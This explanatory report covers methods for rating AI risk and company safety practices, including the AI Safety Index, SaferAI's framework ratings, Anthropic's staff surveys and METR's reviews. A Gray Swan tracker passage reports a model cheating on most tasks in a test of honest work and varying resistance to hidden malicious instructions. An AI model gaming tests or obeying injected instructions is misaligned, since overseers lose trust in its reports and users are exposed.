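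The result shows that experts are not all equally good, but it does not refute equal weighting, contrary to what Cooke and colleagues argue. Even if some experts are consistently better, ten questions can be too few to identify them, and equal weights can then give a better answer than badly estimated ones. The ice-sheet weights changed completely when three questions were missing, which suggests that this happens.

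Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to an IDEA panel's existing estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that performance weights can improve the results, but that nobody can guarantee this beforehand. They think seed questions are mainly useful for validation, whichever weights the organiser uses. That seems the best reason for an AI panel to use them. An organiser who keeps equal weights can still report, for example, that the panel's combined ranges contained the true answer to eight of ten seed questions.

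### Seed questions for AI

Good seed questions are hard to find. Hemming and colleagues advise that they should draw on the same knowledge as the real questions, take a similar format, and be neither easy to guess nor impossible to answer. The questions should preferably be about the future, and at least two people who know the field should review them. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the questions.

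Benchmarks are an obvious source for AI, because testers often have results that they haven't published yet. A seed question might ask how many of Cybench's 40 tasks a named model solved in a forthcoming report. Other sources cover different parts of what a rater needs to know:

| Seed question | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished benchmark score for a named model | Knowledge of what current models can do | Whether success on the benchmark carries over to real tasks |
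| The result of an uplift study that is awaiting publication | Judgement of how much a model helps people | Whether criminals would behave like volunteers |
| The number of ransomware attacks in next month's police figures | Knowledge of the criminals | The effect of AI on their success |
| The score of a model due for release within weeks | Forecasts of progress in the short run | Forecasts for 2030 |

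Seed questions about benchmark scores alone would not have helped with the malware pilot, where Murray and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about what benchmark success means for real attacks. An expert could predict every benchmark score and still be wrong about that. Whoever did best on the seed questions would have gained extra weight for a skill that had little to do with the disagreement, and the combined answer for the fourth puzzle could have been anywhere from 33% to 60% depending on who that was. Uplift studies make better seed questions, because predicting their results requires the same inference from a model's abilities to people's success.

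Raters' errors on benchmark scores also tend to go in the same direction. If a new model is far better than expected, most raters will underestimate its scores on all ten benchmarks for the same reason. Calleo shows that the usual calibration score treats these as ten separate mistakes and so judges good experts too harshly. In three studies with related seed questions, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Adding benchmarks for the same model therefore helps little, and ten questions about different models, kinds of task and kinds of data are better than twenty about one release.

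No practical set of seed questions can test judgements about very rare events. An expert whose 5% and 95% values are excellent may still be very poor at telling a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk, and finding out would take thousands of questions. Staff of AI companies may already know the unpublished scores, so they need different questions. Ten seed questions also require 30 extra numbers from each expert, which is a lot for a panel that may have only two hours. A sensible compromise for a small panel is to ask about ten varied seed questions, publish the equally weighted result as the main one, and show the performance-weighted result next to it. If the two lead to different decisions, the organiser should find out which experts cause the difference and why.

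### Averaging levels and grades

Levels and letter grades have an order, but no fixed distance between them. An average assumes that every step is equally large. Suppose that three reviewers grade two companies' safety practices, and the organiser converts the letters into points:

| Points for A, B, C, D | Company X: B, B, B | Company Y: A, A, D |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
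| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Depending on the points assigned to each grade, the companies tie, Y wins or X wins, although no reviewer has changed a grade. The usual points, in the top row, come from school grading and don't show whether the gap between companies with an A and a B is as large as the gap between companies with a B and a C.

Averaging level numbers can greatly understate the expected loss when each level covers much larger losses than the one before. In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Level 3 ended at a loss of USD 100 million and Level 5 began at USD 100 billion. If one expert expects Level 1 and another Level 5, the average level is 3, but the average loss is at least USD 50 billion, 500 times the upper limit of Level 3.

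The median level avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels. It is also better to report how many raters chose each level, or how many chose Level 3 or higher if Level 3 triggers some action. A reader learns more from "four of nine raters chose Level 3 or higher" than from an average of 2.4.

Combining grades for different subjects raises a further problem, since the organiser must decide how much each subject counts. An organiser who simply averages has also decided, perhaps without noticing. Here are two invented companies, with the usual points:

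| Category | Company M | Company N |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A (4) | C (2) |
| Security | C (2) | B (3) |
| Whistleblower protection | D (1) | B (3) |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.67 |

Company N is ahead. If the organiser splits testing into tests for dangerous abilities and tests for misuse, and both companies keep the same grade for each half, Company M's average rises to 2.75, Company N's falls to 2.50, and M is ahead. The split raises testing's share of the total from a third to half, although the organiser has said nothing about weights. A category in which every company gets the same grade has no influence on the ranking, however important it is.

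This matters for any index with an overall grade, including the AI Safety Index, which averages its reviewers' grades. The organiser should state the weights, say who chose them, and publish the grades for each category so that readers can apply their own weights. It also helps to recalculate the ranking with a few other reasonable weights and point scales. If one company does at least as well as another in every category, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Otherwise their order depends partly on what the organiser values, and if it changes under reasonable alternatives, the two should share a place.

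## Grading the safety practices of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel to judge what AI companies do for safety and how much each practice matters. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, first published the index in November 2024 and now issues two editions a year. It hopes that comparing companies publicly will put "reputational pressure" on them, according to its two-page summary.

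### From documents to a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The institute produced the grades as follows:

1. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, such as safety policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions.
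2. They sorted the evidence into grading sheets for six domains. The sheets also summarised Chinese, European and American rules, so that reviewers could see what the law already asked of each company.
3. Seven outside reviewers, all volunteers, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The sheets set absolute standards, so every company could fail or pass.
4. The institute turned the letters into numbers, averaged them across reviewers to get a domain score, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

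Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. Governance and Accountability, for example, has four indicators: the company's legal structure, how open it is about its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and whether staff feel safe using it. Reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A reviewer who weights all four indicators equally might give Meta a C, while one who thinks a policy is worthless if staff are afraid to use it might give a D. The institute lets reviewers choose the weights so that they can stress what they consider critical, but it concedes that this makes grades less consistent.

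The published method includes no discussion and no second round, which makes the index a one-shot survey.

### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
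| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the letter grades. Reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model in the index, and that almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after staff were already using the model widely inside the company.

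Weighting the six domains differently would barely change the top and bottom of the ranking, because Anthropic has the best or joint best letter grade in every domain and Mistral has the worst or joint worst.

### How averages become letters

The two official descriptions of how grades convert to points differ. In the full report and the summary, an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. The Future of Life Institute's web page lists only whole letters, worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a reader can't tell whether a reviewer's B- counted as 2.7 or 3.0 in the average.

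The published letters fit the scale with pluses and minuses if the institute always rounds down, so that a company needs at least 2.7 for a B-. If it rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. That would contradict the institute's statements that no company scored above a C+ and that one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

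The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The institute says that not every reviewer graded every domain, but its account of the method doesn't give the number who graded each one. If three people graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by one step, from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.017 (0.3 ÷ 3 ÷ 6). That is most of what OpenAI needed for a C+ and more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so those two should share fifth place.

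Confidentiality helps reviewers to grade frankly, but the institute could publish the spread without names, for example "one B, three Cs and a D".

### Silence and poor practice

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Not answering hurts a company because the reviewers have less evidence and because answering is itself one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. Companies that answer can also get credit for things they haven't made public. For instance, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of theirs, partly through the survey.

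An F can mean different things. xAI's F for Current Harms followed reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual abuse imagery of children on a large scale. For the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official statements are true.

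The survey was not decisive, though. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba Cloud did not, and their overall scores are almost identical.

One remedy would be a separate mark for "not enough evidence", like the "Don't know" option that the OECD's experts asked for. But a company could then avoid a bad grade by saying nothing, and a developer of powerful AI arguably owes the public some evidence. The institute could address both concerns by publishing two scores for each company, one that counts missing evidence as failure and one that leaves it out. If the two scores were far apart, readers would know that the lower one mostly reflects missing evidence.

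Because the grades rely on public evidence, a company can also improve its grade without improving safety. The web page lists steps companies can take to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and many of these consist of publishing something, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Staff and journalists can hold a company to a published policy, but reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies.

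### Changes between editions

Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell. The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow such trends, but several things changed between these two editions.

The index added two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one on military use of AI. Both belong to Current Harms, one of the three domains in which xAI got an F. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not answer the survey. One reviewer, Robert Trager of Oxford University, was new to the panel. xAI's record may well have become worse, but we can't tell from the scores how much of its fall has other causes.

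The institute can't recalculate the scores without the new indicators, because reviewers grade whole domains rather than single indicators. The other five domains kept the same indicators and most of the panel stayed, so for those domains the institute could publish the average change among reviewers who took part both times. To test whether the panel has become stricter, it could also mix a few of the previous edition's sheets, with the dates removed, in with the new ones.

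A company's grade can also stay the same or rise after the company weakens a safety commitment. Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta improved, although the reviewers concluded that both, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Improvements in other areas may have made up for this, or the panel may have given the pledges little weight.

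### Whose idea of safety?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent people who share that concern, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The institute chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, which does not ensure a range of opinion. The reviewers disagree with each other. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, and one argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. But these criticisms would lower the grades, and no reviewer argues in the report's main findings that the companies are too cautious.

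The choice of domains matters at least as much as the choice of experts. Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, makes up a sixth of the overall score, and no company scored above a D+ in it. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. Without that domain, Anthropic's score would be between 2.85 and 2.94, a B-. People who think that superhuman AI is far away, or that nobody could plan for it yet, would probably prefer that figure, while those who expect it within a few years may think a sixth is too little.

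Mistral objected to the criteria. It told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. In a statement to Axios, it argued that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral also says it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for rivals' negligence (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

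The objection is partly right. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is nearly impossible for the company to do once people can download the model. But on other indicators, companies earn credit for giving outside testers and researchers access to their models, and a company with open models can publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers as easily as any other. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release many open models, and they scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

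Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he had expected more from Mistral because Europe had led on AI safety, and that the institute had contacted the company many times without getting its survey back. His reply explains some of the missing evidence but does not address the complaint about the criteria. The institute could do that by adding a reviewer who has worked on the safety of open models and marking the indicators that don't apply to such models.

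### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, the organisation behind the malware exercise, grades only companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and limit severe risks. Its assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers can therefore check any single judgement, which they can't do with the index's domain averages.

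Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a scale on which 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice and 100% means exemplary implementation. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that the index does not cover, came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

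Both assessments put Anthropic first but find its framework far from adequate, and both find that some companies have weakened their commitments. They also criticise thresholds that nobody can measure, a lack of independent audits, and promises that depend on what competitors do. They rank the companies similarly. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A year later, the index's Safety Frameworks grades put these five in the same order, except that Google DeepMind was ahead of Meta.

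This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for that domain and only scored the companies separately. If SaferAI had overlooked an important practice, both assessments would probably have missed it.

The two raters' grades differ far more than their rankings of the companies. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the institute's panel, about two-thirds of the way from an F to an A, and about a third of the available marks from SaferAI. The frameworks changed between the two assessments, but most of the difference probably comes from SaferAI's stricter standard, which is similar to what regulators expect of a nuclear plant. A company's ranking is therefore easier to trust than its grade.

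### An index built from tests alone

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that doesn't use an expert panel. It combines five sets of test questions that measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same kind. The second measure prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything. Publishing a policy doesn't improve a company's score.

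Designing such a test still involves value judgements. Artificial Analysis chose to give refusals more weight than helpful answers. Its test covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. Such tests also can't show whether a company would delay a release or listen to a worried employee.

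Even in test results, a company's position can depend on the test. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of the tasks in a test of whether models do the work honestly. Open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. This partly supports the low marks of companies with open models, though the tests cover their products and not their governance.

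The Future of Life Institute's index includes four safety benchmarks, all in its Current Harms category. Its reviewers treated good results as "basic functionality" and marked companies down for real-world harm, such as lawsuits over users' suicides. Tests and panels measure different things, so a buyer choosing a model should look at tests of that model first. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly describes the index as more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

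### Reading a C+

Anthropic's C+ means that a panel concerned about advanced AI judged, from the evidence available on 3 June 2026, that the company's practices were on average the best of the nine companies graded but well short of what the panel would like to see. The grade does not measure the chance that an Anthropic model will cause harm, and a score twice as high as Meta's does not mean that Anthropic is twice as safe. The grade also does not cover models released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Gray Swan tested.

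Anthropic's six domain grades are more useful than the C+ that averages them, because the average doesn't show how the company did in any one area. A journalist who wants to know whether an employee could safely report a problem at Anthropic can look at the B for governance, and someone worried about losing control of future systems can look at the D+ for existential safety.

Readers of the next edition should ask for:

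- the number of reviewers in each domain and the spread of their grades
- one conversion table, with the rounding rule
- a score with missing evidence left out, next to the present one
- grades for single indicators, with a quotation or a fact behind each, as SaferAI provides
- a comparison with the previous edition based on the same reviewers and indicators
- at least one reviewer who doubts that catastrophic risk deserves so much weight

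Most of these would take little work, since the institute must already have much of the information. Grading each indicator separately would take the most work, because a reviewer who covers every domain would have to give 333 grades (37 indicators for each of nine companies), and the reviewers are volunteers. The institute could begin with the four indicators on safety frameworks, for which it already uses SaferAI's evidence.

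## Rating a model before a release decision

Before releasing a model, a company has to judge it, usually against a threshold it wrote down in advance, such as the point where AI could do a researcher's job. When tests can't show whether the model has crossed that threshold, someone has to rate it.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It considers whether the model could take over AI research, which the company fears could speed up AI progress enough to create many other risks. Anthropic could no longer rule this out with its tests. The model scored at or near the maximum on one set of research tasks and 0.613 on another. A score below 0.6 on the second set would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model did not match an entry-level researcher, a threshold the test designer had chosen by judgement.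 Scoring above it doesn't prove that a model can do the job, so the company relied mainly on a survey.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. The staff said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

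METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to the questionnaire. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the questionnaire on several points. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw no chance.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, so METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that 15 people answered below 50% and one did not answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though METR had read only summaries of the conversations.

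Even without pressure, this kind of follow-up biases the result, because Anthropic checked only the answers that implied danger. If any of the other eleven had been thinking of a harder threshold, the follow-up would have missed it. It would have been better to question all 16 again, or a random few from each side.

The survey's framing may also have lowered the answers. Its title named ASL-4, the next tier of Anthropic's safety levels, and staff read in the opening that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that tier in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, a description of how long each had used the model, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

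Anthropic's report also gives no rule for what to do when staff disagree. Suppose the eleven had meant 10% and the five had meant 60%. The average is about 26%, so the model would pass whether the company used the majority view or the average. But a company might well want stronger security if there is a one-in-four chance that its model can replace researchers, and it can decide this before anyone answers.

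The survey asked only about full replacement. Anthropic's own safety recommendations for the industry also mention AI that would "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. METR pointed out that this could happen if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had shown the model's limits. METR could also draw on months of public use, which is never possible before a release, and in that time nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of science.

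### How much faster staff think they work

Anthropic also asks staff how much AI speeds up their work. The table combines the February report with three other sources: a forum post by wunan about an Anthropic system card, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Model and respondents | Self-reported productivity, compared with no AI |
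|---|---|
| Model in the system card that wunan discusses, heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff | Median 2x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mean 4x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| Best internal model, October 2026, informal polls | About 12x |

The groups and methods differ, so the table shows the direction of change more reliably than its rate. Answers about replacing a junior researcher changed similarly. Todd reports that four respondents gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of being able to replace one within three months.

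Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the 4x figure. Redwood's best guess was about 1.55x, and it expected Anthropic employees who had thought carefully to give a number closer to 1.5x than 4x. It also estimated that a true 4x productivity gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, because human labour is only one input to progress.

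*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR considered the polls in which staff reported a 12x speedup very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)), because the other half takes as long as before.

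Ratings also depend on which quantity people are asked to estimate. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was 3x, but the median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. A person who uses AI to finish low-priority tasks gains more speed than value.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, avoided self-reports by using Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

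### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading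 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the acceleration. It had access to staff surveys, data on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the acceleration to be about 2x on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to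 the use of AI.

METR called these conclusions subjective. They are expert ratings built on measurements, which also depend on choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x if models from other companies are included. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

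An estimate this uncertain can't show whether a company is above or below a factor of 2. If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a range of belief around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then probably be true, but it would be a poor guide to what the company should do. A clearer rule would attach a probability to the threshold, for instance by requiring the precautions once there is a 20% chance that the factor exceeds 2.

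On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Its policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

Including expectations makes sense because measurements lag. Infobae reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. But outsiders can't check expectations when they are made, and a company with a more relaxed forecast could use the same rule to postpone its precautions.

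### What independence adds

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims under different terms. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different part of the August report and is based only on the company's internal version.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
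| Research automation, February report | An unpublished supplement, the survey questions and summaries of follow-ups | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Acceleration, October 2026 | Internal data, staff time and about 15 interviews | Redaction of anything not public | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

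Much of what METR contributed depended on its access. METR could criticise the survey because it had the questions, and compare the public and private estimates because it had both. An equally independent reviewer with only the published reports would have missed most of this.

METR had the most access in the acceleration review, but readers saw the least evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help other developers go faster.

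Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. One reason to give it weight is that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it did not simply confirm its own view. METR's interests were also separate from Anthropic's. However, METR used Anthropic's index and data and met frequently with two of the company's specialists on the subject, so a mistake in Anthropic's data could easily have become METR's as well.

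Two steps could help without revealing any secrets. A second group could judge the same evidence separately under the same confidentiality terms. METR could also publish each team member's estimate anonymously, which would be informative because Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff on the project, not all, judged a doubling likely.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Staff surveys and acceleration estimates concern what a model can do, not how much harm will follow. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* connects capability to harm with risk models. Each risk model covers one kind of attack and multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. If a risk model has ten such quantities, an expert answering IDEA's four-part question for each one gives 40 estimates per round.

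Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year. Each attack has three steps with a 25% chance of success each, and every successful attack costs the victims USD 1 million. An attempt succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.25³), so the expected damage is about USD 16 million a year. If a new AI model raises the chance of success at one step to 35%, the expected damage grows by a factor of 1.4 to about USD 22 million. If it raises the chance at all three steps to 35%, the expected damage grows by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, to about USD 43 million.

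Errors multiply in the same way. The table assumes that raters are typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 on each number.

| Numbers multiplied | Typical error if mistakes are independent | Error if all mistakes go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 3 | 1.8x | 2.7x |
| 6 | 2.3x | 7.5x |
| 10 | 2.9x | 29x |

Raters are likely to make mistakes in the same direction when they share a belief that affects every step, such as the belief that skill at hacking puzzles transfers to real attacks. Raters in the malware pilot disagreed about that belief. Errors can be largest in the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

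*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, with a risk model for each. Nine experts rated one risk model in two rounds, and language models rated the other eight. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, and they varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. In seven of the nine risk models, the leading AI systems of the time raised the total risk. The paper recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

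One expert reviewed each model's starting values, which are the values without AI. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, the researchers gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one test of one person, and a reviewer who shares the researchers' mistaken beliefs would not object to numbers based on them.

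SaferAI also keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose that expert A gives each of three steps a 20% chance and expert B gives each 50%. Averaging step by step gives 35% for each, so the whole attack has a 4.3% chance of success. But A's own answers imply a 0.8% chance and B's imply 12.5%, which average to 6.7%. If the limit is 5%, the model passes by the first method and fails by the second. Keeping the answers together is better because it averages views that the experts actually hold, and neither expert believes that each step has a 35% chance. The drawback is that every expert has to rate every step, so the organiser can't reduce the work by giving different steps to different panels.

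Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half of the groups succeed at each step 50% of the time while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is 30%, and multiplying the three averages gives 2.7%. The actual chance of completing all three steps is 6.3%, because the groups that get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Experts should therefore rate each step for groups that have completed the earlier steps, which in this example gives 30%, 43% and 48%.

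*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes some simplifications that push its estimates down. It leaves out routes to success that nobody has listed and the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it works more often. Extreme losses need separate treatment because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average.

To apply a threshold, the organiser has to estimate how much of the total risk comes from the scenario. If society accepts USD 500 million a year from AI-assisted crime and this kind of attack makes up a tenth of it, the limit for the scenario is USD 50 million. At 35% per step, the estimate for the attack is USD 43 million, just under the limit. If the experts were too low by a factor of 1.4 on all three steps, the figure would be USD 118 million. A result so close to the limit can't justify a release by itself. The organiser should find the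 step where the experts' disagreement affects the total most and look for evidence about it.

If the panel is divided, the report should show each expert's total next to the limit, so readers can see whether the disagreement affects the decision.

### Rating the doubts in a safety case

A safety case rests on several claims, and any of them can be false. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reviews several proposals for giving the claims probabilities and combining them. A Delphi panel can do this by rating the doubts:

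1. The company writes down the main claim and the smaller claims that support it.
2. People who didn't write the case list what could make each claim false.
3. The panellists rate how likely each doubt is to be correct, in two Delphi rounds.
4. The company investigates the doubts that matter most, and the panel rates those once more.
5. The organiser combines the remaining doubts into one probability.

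METR's objections to the February report can serve as an example, since Anthropic's reasoning there is a short safety case. The probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Doubt | Chance that the doubt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't replace an entry-level researcher | The survey made the model look less capable than it is | 10% |
| AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields | Another field, such as cyberattack research, could come first | 5% |
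| Without full automation, the risk is low | Partial automation could speed up progress dangerously | 20% |

If the doubts are independent and any one of them defeats the argument, the probability that the argument holds is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%. If they are not independent, the probability can range from 65%, when no two doubts can both be correct, to 80%, when the smaller doubts are correct only if the largest one is.

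The independence assumption matters much more when there are more claims. Twenty doubts of 1% each leave 82% confidence if they are independent, but confidence could be anywhere from 80% to 99% depending on how much the doubts overlap. To reach 99% with twenty independent doubts, the panel would have to put each at about 0.05%, and few people can tell a 0.05% doubt from a 0.5% one.

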